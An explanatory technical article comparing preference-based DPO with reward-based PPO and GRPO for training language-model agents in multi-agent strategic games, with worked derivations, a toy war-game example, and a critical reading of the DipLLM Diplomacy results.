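# Game results versus preference labels for training agents in multi-agent strategic games

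## How do preference labels and game results each train an agent?

An agent is a program that chooses moves in a strategic game such as chess, poker or the board game Diplomacy. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In recent work the policy is often a large language model, which takes a description of the board as input and produces moves as text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make good actions more probable, which requires some signal of which actions are good.

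The game itself can supply a training signal. An outcome reward is a number computed from how the game ended, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A person or a program can also compare two moves or plans and mark the better one, which produces a preference pair. Preference pairs became popular for teaching language models to write answers that people like, a task with no built-in score. A common algorithm for learning from rewards is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and a common one for learning from pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Language models have also become strong players of strategic games. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned language model that outperformed Cicero, an earlier specialist agent, at Diplomacy without messages between players, using 1.5% as much training data. Choosing between PPO and DPO for such an agent requires knowing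 how each method uses a record of play.

### A game with several players

The usual mathematical description is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its parts: a set of players, a set of states (some of which end the game), a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a rule for how one state leads to the next. Xu and colleagues describe Diplomacy in this way. In every state $s$, all $n$ players choose at the same moment, and player $i$ receives

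$$r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

The reward of each player therefore depends on what everybody did.

In a small invented war game, Red commands an army and a fleet, and Blue commands one army that holds a port. Both sides write their orders in secret, the orders take effect together, and the game ends. Red has two sensible plans. In the supported attack, Red's army marches on the port with the fleet's help. In the lone attack, the army marches by itself while the fleet guards Red's home harbour. Blue's army can stay in the port or leave to raid that harbour. The supported attack beats Blue's army if it stays, but leaves the harbour open to a raid. The lone attack fails if Blue's army stays and succeeds if it leaves, because the fleet then beats off the raid.

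| | Blue stays in the port | Blue raids the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Red: supported attack | Red 1, Blue 0 | Red 0, Blue 1 |
| Red: lone attack | Red 0, Blue 1 | Red 1, Blue 0 |

Call this position the standoff. It follows an opening turn in which both sides move their pieces into place and nobody earns a reward.

"Joint action" has two meanings here. It can mean the orders one player gives to all its units, such as Red's army and fleet. In the theory of Markov games, it means the moves of all players together, such as Red's supported attack and Blue's raid. The difference is large in Diplomacy, which has seven players and lets a single player control up to 34 units.

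In the standoff, one side's gain is the other's loss. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such two-player zero-sum games as a special case of general-sum games, in which the players' interests may conflict only in part. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters do best by cooperating, but either can settle for smaller prey alone. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) models it as a two-player Markov game. Whether or not the players' interests fully conflict, a plan's value depends on the other players' policies. If Blue stays in the port four times out of five, Red's supported attack wins 80% of the time and the lone attack 20%. If Blue changes how often it stays, both figures change, even if Red's orders remain the same.

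### Three choices behind a training signal

Training an agent on preference labels or game results involves three separate choices: who supplies the signal, what form it takes, and whose play produced the data. Discussions often merge these choices into a single comparison between "DPO on human labels" and "PPO on game results".

Preference labels may come from people, another model, or the game's own rules. DPO does not require human labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, used human labels for summaries of forum posts but a sentiment classifier's labels for film reviews. A language model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and the classifier's scores determined which continuation was preferred in each of the six possible pairs.

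A training signal is either a comparison or a number, and each can be converted into the other. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) converted numbers into comparisons in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For open-ended requests, they scored several responses with a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) and paired the highest with the lowest. For mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. Game results can be converted just as easily by pairing a won game with a lost game from the same position and labeling the plan in the won game as better.

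On-policy training uses actions that the current policy has just produced, while offline training uses a collection fixed before training began. DPO usually runs offline and PPO on-policy, but the DPO loss works with either. Lanchantin and colleagues used this to isolate the effect of the data. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with the same loss and changed only how often the model that generated the responses received the newly trained weights. On a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% before training to 53.7% with offline DPO and 58.7% with fully on-policy DPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, reached 58.1%. On open-ended requests judged by another model, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons against a baseline, on-policy DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. In these tasks, then, much of the apparent gap between DPO and reinforcement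 learning came from using old rather than fresh data. The tasks were single exchanges with no opponent. In a game, the policy also affects which positions arise, so data could well become outdated faster, though the experiment does not test that.

An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, describes DPO, PPO and several simpler methods with one formula that separates the source of the data, the source of the reward and the algorithm that turns reward into an update. One of the simpler methods keeps correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. The researchers tested it with answers sampled from the starting model and with answers sampled from the model as it learned. The two versions performed about equally at first, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better once the model had moved away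 from its starting point.

| Set-up | Supplier of the signal | Form | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | people | comparison | offline |
| DPO on a classifier's labels | another model | comparison | offline |
| On-policy DPO on checked answers | a checking program | comparison | on-policy |
| PPO on a reward model | people, through a model fitted to their labels | comparison converted to a number | on-policy |
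| PPO on game results | the game | number | on-policy |

The top and bottom rows differ in every column, so if one beats the other, the score alone cannot show which differences were responsible.

### How DPO turns a comparison into an update

DPO starts from an objective that contains a reward, and then removes the reward by algebra. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, the starting model from which training discourages the policy from straying. In a game, $a$ might be the complete set of orders for one player's units. The objective is

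$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The right-hand term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ over the actions the policy chooses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default.

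**The closed-form solution.** Put both terms inside one average, divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(s,a)\right].$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

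$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(s)$. Since $Z(s)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the divergence matters. It reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

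Suppose the reference policy in the standoff picks each of Red's two plans half the time, and the supported attack wins 80% of games while the other plan wins 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses the supported attack with probability 0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is lighter and the probability rises to 0.998.

$Z(s)$ has two terms when there are two plans, but for a language model it is a sum over every text the model could write, which would take far too much computation. In Diplomacy, even a sum over one player's legal combinations of orders can have more than $10^{64}$ terms.

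**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

The troublesome sum is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that is the same for every action in situation $s$.

**The Bradley–Terry model.** To connect rewards to labels, DPO needs an assumption about how labels arise. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score and makes the chance of being preferred depend only on the difference in scores:

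$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $a_w$ is the option marked better and $a_l$ is the option marked worse. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a score gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings use a special case of the same model, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match.

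**The cancellation and the loss.** Substitute the rearranged reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term $\beta \log Z(s)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it vanishes. What remains contains only policies. Replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable. That is the DPO loss:

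$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

Training uses only the probabilities that two models, the policy and a reference, assign to two known options, so it needs no separate reward model or new games. Each update raises the probability of the better option relative to the worse one. The update is strongest when the policy, measured against the reference, still favors the worse option. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

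The $Z$ terms cancel because both options start from the same situation. They would differ if one plan came from the standoff and the other from a different position. For the same reason, the labels contain no information about whether a position is good. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on $s$ to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A label favouring the supported attack is therefore the same whether Red is winning comfortably or has only a small chance left. The derivation also assumes that choosing $a$ is the whole decision and that the reward follows immediately, which fits answering a question better than playing the opening turn of a long game.

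### How PPO turns a finished game into an update

PPO learns from rewards and does not need pairs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed it as a general method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Training repeats a cycle of playing games with the current policy, estimating how good each action was, adjusting the policy a little, and discarding the old games.

In the sampling stage, several copies of the policy play in parallel and record every state, action and reward. In an ordinary game, most rewards are zero until the end. If every action in a won game received the same credit, training would make blunders more likely along with good moves. To avoid this, PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, the value function $V(s)$, which estimates the total reward the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, this is the chance of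 winning.

The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's expected result in that situation. PPO builds it from one-step surprises:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the calculation relies on later events rather than on value estimates. Suppose that $V$ estimates Red's chance of winning as 0.4 in the opening and 0.5 in the standoff. Red makes an opening move that leads to the standoff, attacks with support, and wins. Without discounting, the surprise is $0 + 0.5 - 0.4 = +0.1$ for the opening move and $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ for the attack. If $\lambda = 0$, the opening move has an advantage of only 0.1, the improvement in position. If $\lambda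 = 1$, it has an advantage of 0.6, the final result minus the original estimate. PPO uses these advantages to handle credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a result. How well this works depends on the accuracy of $V$, since a wrong estimate misplaces the credit.

To change the policy, PPO compares the new probability of each recorded action with its probability when the game took place:

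$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

It then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

Raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage increases this quantity only until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$, and lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage increases it only until the ratio falls to $1-\epsilon$. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the update can still correct the mistake.

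Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, largely because performance on one task collapsed. They also compared PPO with another method, ACER, on 49 Atari video games. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER, but over the last hundred episodes ACER led by 28 games to 19. None of these tests involved several agents learning at once. In a multi-player game, the value that $V$ estimates depends partly on the other players' policies, which may change during training.

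PPO can also be trained on preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score each answer by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ under the Bradley–Terry assumption. PPO then maximises that score minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call such methods reward-based and DPO reward-free. They point out that the reward model is unnecessary when a true reward is available, as it is for an agent trained on wins and losses. However, training on the true reward does not guarantee a better policy. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues gave one version of PPO the classifier's actual scores, and DPO still earned more reward for the same distance from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues chose PPO's settings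 more carefully and found that it beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming.

When the policy is a language model, the value function takes a lot of memory and computation because it is usually another network of similar size. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that do without it, including GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO samples a group of attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result replaces the advantage in PPO. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy directly to the objective. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, since it compares each attempt only with others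 in the same group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, a case analysed in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

### One record of play through both methods

Suppose Red plays ten games from the standoff, five with each plan. Against a predictable Blue, which stays in the port four times out of five, the supported attack wins four games and the lone attack wins one. Against a less predictable Blue, which stays three times out of five, the supported attack wins three and the lone attack wins two. Red wins half of its games against either Blue, so a well-trained value function gives 0.5 in both cases.

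| | Predictable Blue | Less predictable Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with the supported attack | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Wins with the lone attack | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Preference pair | supported attack better | supported attack better |
| DPO loss before training | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average PPO advantage of the supported attack | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Best probability of the supported attack under the penalised objective, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.998 | 0.881 |

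Suppose DPO receives one label per record, naming the plan that won more often. The labels are identical in both cases, so DPO trains the policy identically and ignores how much more often that plan won. Before training, the policy equals the reference, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If an update moves the probability of the supported attack from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.673 in both cases. The penalised objective from which DPO is derived would have stopped at a probability of 0.881 against the less predictable Blue. With a single label and nothing to contradict it, the DPO loss has no such stopping point and keeps falling as the odds in favour of the supported attack grow.

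PPO receives the ten results one by one. Every win has an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ and every loss $-0.5$, whichever plan Red used. Against the predictable Blue, the supported attack has four wins and one loss, so its average advantage is +0.3. Against the other Blue, the average is +0.1. At the start of the update, the PPO objective therefore rises three times as steeply in the predictable case, and a few small gradient steps change the policy more. Clipping sets the same limit in both cases. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective peaks when the probability of the supported attack reaches 0.6, because $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. Red must then play new games before the probability can rise further. If Blue never adapted and there were no penalty, repeated updates would eventually push the supported attack towards certainty in both cases. A larger average advantage makes PPO approach that point faster,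 but it changes the final policy only when the objective also includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

PPO's signal carries this extra information but is noisier. The supported attack was a sound plan, but it lost one game against the predictable Blue, and PPO counts that loss against it. Another ten games could easily have come out differently. The DPO label already averages over the five games, and the training program can reuse it any number of times, whereas PPO discards its games after a few passes. Neither signal records Blue's move, although that move decided every game.

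How much DPO loses depends on how the labels are produced. Suppose that, instead of using one label for the whole record, we match each supported attack with each lone attack and label a pair whenever one game was a win and the other a loss. Against the predictable Blue, 16 of the 25 matches favour the supported attack, one favours the lone attack, and eight are ties that yield no label. Against the less predictable Blue, the counts are nine, four and twelve. The proportion of labels that disagree now reflects the size of the difference in win rates. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would settle at probabilities of 0.94 and 0.69 for the supported attack, whereas the penalised objective for win rates gives 0.65 and 0.55 at the same $\beta$. The values differ because the Bradley–Terry model converts disagreement between labels into a score on a different scale from the chance of winning.

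Another remedy is to make the loss depend on how much better the preferred option is. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts a margin inside $\sigma$ that increases with the difference between the two options' scores, so a much better option needs a larger lead in probability. If the margin is the difference in win rates, the starting loss becomes 1.04 for the predictable Blue and 0.80 for the other, which distinguishes the two records. In tests on sentiment, toxicity and summarisation, the method usually beat ordinary DPO, especially when preference pairs were scarce. However, it needs the scores, and in a game, win rates good enough to set the margins could also be used directly by a reward-based method.

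GRPO sits between the two methods. With all of the same ten games in one group, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each win counts +1 and each loss −1. The balance between the plans still reflects how often each won. But if the group has only two attempts, one for each plan, and the rewards are the plans' win rates, then rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the general result that only the order of the rewards matters in groups of two. GRPO can therefore lose the size of the difference, as DPO does, even though it takes numbers as input.

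The resemblance goes further when the only rewards are wins and losses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, GRPO's update is a weighted average over all pairs of one won and one lost attempt, and that each pair pushes the policy in the same direction as it would under DPO, though with a different weight. In the record against the predictable Blue, five wins and five losses make 25 such pairs. The supported attack won and the lone attack lost in 16 of them, and the reverse happened in one. The other eight compare a plan with itself and cancel out. This leaves the same 16 and 1 as in the game-by-game labels used for DPO.

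## What happened when DPO and PPO were tried in Diplomacy?

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and nobody can get far without help from others. While building DipLLM, their language-model agent for the game, Xu and colleagues also trained agents with PPO and DPO. The PPO agent played well, while the DPO agent lost all its territory in most of its games. They report the comparison in one paragraph and a small table in an appendix.

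### Seven powers and simultaneous orders

Each player commands one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each. On a movement turn, a unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. A power that captures centres can build more units, and one that loses centres may have to disband some. The first power to hold 18 centres wins. If nobody gets that far, the remaining players can agree to a draw. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 human games for *No Press Diplomacy* and found that 60% ended in draws.

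In no-press Diplomacy, players are not allowed to send messages. They can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting another power's unit to propose an alliance.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how orders interact. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany sends its army in Munich to the same place. The two have equal strength, so neither gets in. If France's army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont on the same turn, the support fails and neither army gets in. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so France cannot wait to see what Italy does. A predictable player is easy to exploit, so a good policy has to vary its orders.

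The number of joint actions available to a player grows very quickly as the player gains units. On the first turn a unit has about ten legal orders, so a power with three units has roughly 1,000 joint actions. Later in the game units average 26 orders each, so a power with 15 units has $26^{15}$ joint actions, which is more than $10^{21}$. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the maximum at 17 units per player, which fits the rule that an eighteenth centre wins the game. Xu and colleagues give each player up to 34 units and up to $10^{64}$ choices, but those figures fit the whole board. In 21,831 human games, Anthony and colleagues found at most about $10^{64}$ combinations of legal orders for all seven players together, with a median of about $10^{46}$.

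Only a few of these combinations may matter. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France is strong against all but two of Austria's joint actions. Picking Austria's orders at random would produce one of those two about once in a million tries.

Researchers usually measure results with the sum-of-squares score, which divides the credit for a drawn game. If player $i$ ends with $C_i$ supply centres, its score is

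$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If a draw leaves the seven powers with 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centres, the leader holds 29% of the centres but scores 100/230, or 43%, while the power with four centres scores 7%. A power with no centres scores zero. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so equally strong agents average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### How DipLLM learned to play

DipLLM starts from Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters. If the model had to order every unit at once, it would face the full range of joint actions. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for one unit's order at a time and add each chosen order to the next prompt. For a player with $D$ units, the probability of the complete joint action is the product of the separate probabilities:

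$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1}).$$

In one sample prompt, the model plays Turkey and has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea to support a move to Greece by its fleet in the Ionian Sea. That fleet has six candidate orders, and the supports have no effect unless it moves to Greece. The prompt includes the earlier orders, so the model can take this into account.

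The games in the training data came from DipNet, an agent that Paquette and colleagues trained to imitate human players. A search algorithm called piKL-Hedge then estimated the value of joint actions in positions from those games.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL-Hedge in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They wanted moves that were strong but still resembled human play. Each player $i$ in the search tries to maximise

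$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i],$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is an anchor policy learned from human games. This is the same kind of objective that DPO starts from, with the anchor in place of the reference policy and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The difference is that the reward now depends on what the other players do, and the search has to work that out at the same time.

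In Diplomacy, piKL-Hedge looks one turn ahead. It takes a short list of likely joint actions for each player's units, and a value network estimates how good the resulting position would be for everyone. The search then runs in rounds. In each round, every player samples a joint action from its current policy. The algorithm checks what each of a player's candidates would have earned against the others' sampled orders and updates the candidate's average value, $Q_i$. The player's policy moves towards

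$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a) \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Xu and colleagues ran the search for 256 rounds with 50 candidate actions. Because every player's policy shifts during the search, the values can differ greatly from win rates against a fixed opponent. In the standoff between Red and Blue, suppose Blue's anchor policy stays in the port 80% of the time, Red's anchor policy picks each of its two plans half the time, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The supported attack would win 80% of games against Blue's anchor. But as Red chooses that plan more often, raiding works better for Blue, so Blue leaves the port more often. The search settles with Red choosing the supported attack 57% of the time and Blue staying 51% of the time, so the attack's value falls to 0.51.

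Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing only its own policy. The theorem does not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players, but the method still worked well there. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

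Xu and colleagues used the search values to weight their training examples. DipLLM's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\phi(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1}) \cdot \exp(Q^d)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model and $Q^d$ is the value attached to the order for unit $d$. Without the exponential, this would be ordinary imitation, which makes recorded orders more probable. The exponential makes orders with higher values count for more. If two plans appear equally often in the data and have values of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are 2.23 and 1.22, and the policy that fits best chooses the better plan 65% of the time. The method never compares two plans directly. Even a poor order adds some weight in its own favour, whereas DPO pushes the option marked worse down relative to the other.

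Ideally, $Q^d$ would measure the value of one unit's order, averaged in a particular way over everything the remaining units might do. That calculation is too computationally demanding, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a lower bound based on the value of the player's whole joint action. The bound is the same for every unit. So although DipLLM makes the choice of orders easier by splitting it up, its training gives equal weight to all the orders a player gives on one turn, including any that contributed nothing.

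Playing without search in a mixed group of agents, the finished DipLLM agent averaged 23.0%, while Cicero, also without search, averaged 20.8%. With a small training set of 500 games, DipLLM led a version of DipNet fine-tuned on the same games by 6.7 percentage points. The comparison with Cicero's data is less exact because Xu and colleagues had to estimate the number of games from the amount of computing hardware, as Cicero's developers did not publish it.

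### The scores

For the comparison with PPO and DPO, each trained agent played one power against six copies of DipNet. In the table, "most centres" means the agent finished with more centres than any other power, and "survived" means it kept at least one centre without winning.

| Training method | Sum-of-squares score | Won | Most centres | Survived | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM's weighted loss | 29.3% | 25.2% | 29.3% | 45.8% | 29.0% |
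| PPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 34.4% |
| DPO | 1.2% | about 0.7% | 1.3% | 38.2% | 61.1% |

An agent as strong as DipNet would average 14.3%, so PPO produced an agent clearly stronger than DipNet, and DPO produced one far weaker. Defeated agents score zero, so the DPO agent's average score in the games it survived was about 3%, compared with 36% for PPO and 41% for DipLLM's method. The DPO agent was therefore close to elimination in a typical game of this kind.

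DipNet is also a fairly weak opponent. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that its search-based agent scored 51.1% against six copies of DipNet, while two leading human players averaged 39.1%. Those tests used different settings for how randomly DipNet chose its moves, so the numbers give only a rough scale. Even so, an agent that scores 1.2% against DipNet has not learned to play Diplomacy in any useful sense.

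Xu and colleagues blame "the ambiguous nature of preferences in multi-agent strategic settings", especially when a preference concerns joint actions or long-term plans. They say this ambiguity made the labels noisy, which left DPO with little to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but they report no direct test of it, such as measuring how often the worse option was labeled as better, or training DPO again on pairs with a clearer difference in value.

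### What the comparison can show

Xu and colleagues labelled the data by the size of "outcome-based" rewards and did not ask people to judge any moves, so the experiment doesn't show how well people judge moves in Diplomacy. A program can always tell which of two rewards is larger, so any noise in the labels must have come from the rewards themselves, for instance because a bad plan happened to earn more than a good one. Human labels might have contained more errors or fewer.

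The experiment also does not show that final results alone are enough to train a strong agent. The best method learned from search values, which draw on a value network, a model of human play and a calculation of how opponents would respond. A record of wins and losses contains none of these. Xu and colleagues argue that beating PPO shows the advantage of game rewards over noisy preference labels, but PPO also learns from rewards. The PPO result therefore compares two ways of using rewards, possibly with different rewards, and only the DPO result is evidence about preference labels.

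For PPO and DPO, the description is too brief to show what caused the difference. Several missing details could have changed the result:

- **The preference pairs.** Xu and colleagues do not report how many pairs they used or how they chose them. DPO's derivation requires both options to start from the same position. If the pairs mixed positions, the labels would partly reflect which position was better. If the two options had almost equal rewards, many labels could be wrong.
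- **DPO's settings.** There is no value for $\beta$, no learning rate specific to DPO and no statement of the reference policy. A single untuned run could do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with Diplomacy.
- **PPO's reward.** PPO might have learned from wins, final scores, captured centres or the same search values as DipLLM. These choices would give it very different amounts of information.
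- **The format of the orders.** The DPO agent might have ordered its units one at a time, as DipLLM does, or written all the orders in one reply.

Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the last detail matters a great deal. They tested DipLLM with and without fine-tuning, and with and without unit-by-unit orders. The opponents were again six copies of DipNet.

| Orders | Fine-tuned with DipLLM's data | Score | Won | Survived | Defeated |
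|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | no | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| All at once | yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| One unit at a time | no | 9.9% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| One unit at a time | yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 45.9% | 29.0% |

Changing the format alone, with no training on Diplomacy, raised the score from 0.2% to 9.9%, while fine-tuning alone raised it only to 0.8%. So an agent that has to produce all its orders at once plays very poorly, even when its training data comes from the same search that worked well for DipLLM.

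DPO's 1.2% can therefore be interpreted in at least two very different ways. If DPO began with the unit-by-unit model that scored 9.9%, training made the agent much worse, and the cause could be noisy labels, poor settings or a weakness in DPO itself. If the DPO agent instead wrote all its orders at once, it probably started near 0.2%, and 1.2% would be a small improvement, slightly better than the 0.8% from ordinary fine-tuning in that format. The main problem would then be the format, and the labels might have been good.

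The survival rates make it somewhat more likely that DPO used unit-by-unit orders and damaged the agent. The DPO agent survived without winning in 38.2% of its games, close to the 40.0% of the untrained unit-by-unit model and about twice the 19.2% of the fine-tuned model that wrote all its orders at once. It also won an occasional game, which neither of the all-at-once agents did. But different training could also produce similar survival rates by coincidence.

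DPO may also have started from a stronger model, since developers often apply it after a first round of imitation learning. The fully fine-tuned DipLLM scored 29.4%. If DPO started from that model, it removed nearly all of the agent's skill. This is possible given the published numbers.

Xu and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The conference's page for the paper doesn't link to any code. Anyone repeating the comparison from the paper alone would have to choose the starting model, the preference pairs and PPO's reward, and those choices could lead to a different result. A more informative experiment would start both methods from the same unit-by-unit model, give them rewards from the same source, and report the score before and after training.

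## Why can it be unclear which joint action is better?

The DipLLM paper attributes DPO's poor result to ambiguous preferences over joint actions. This ambiguity can have several sources, even within a single turn. One unit's order may be good only in combination with another's. A plan may be good only if the opponents behave in a certain way. There may also be three plans where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so none is best. A remedy for one source does not necessarily help with the others.

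### Orders that work only in combination

Suppose Blue's army stays in the port, and Red's army and fleet are next to it. To take the port, one of Red's units must move in while the other supports it, and either unit can do either. If both move, they collide and neither gets in. If both support, neither attacks. Red's reward is 1 for taking the port and 0 otherwise.

| | Fleet moves | Fleet supports |
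|---|---|---|
| Army moves | 0 | 1 |
| Army supports | 1 | 0 |

A joint action here is the set of orders one player gives their two units. Two joint actions succeed and two fail, so a labeller can produce four correct preference pairs.

| Better | Worse | Implication for the army alone | Implication for the fleet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army moves, fleet supports | Both move | none | support |
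| Army moves, fleet supports | Both support | move | none |
| Army supports, fleet moves | Both move | support | none |
| Army supports, fleet moves | Both support | none | move |

For each unit, one label favours moving and another favours supporting. Suppose that each unit has its own policy, chooses without seeing the other's order, and starts from a reference policy that picks each order half the time. The DPO loss then splits into one part for the army and one for the fleet. If $x$ is the logarithm of the army's odds of moving, the army's part is

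$$-\log \sigma(\beta x) - \log \sigma(-\beta x),$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. The same holds for the fleet. DPO therefore leaves both units choosing at random, and the attack succeeds half the time. More copies of the same correct labels would not help.

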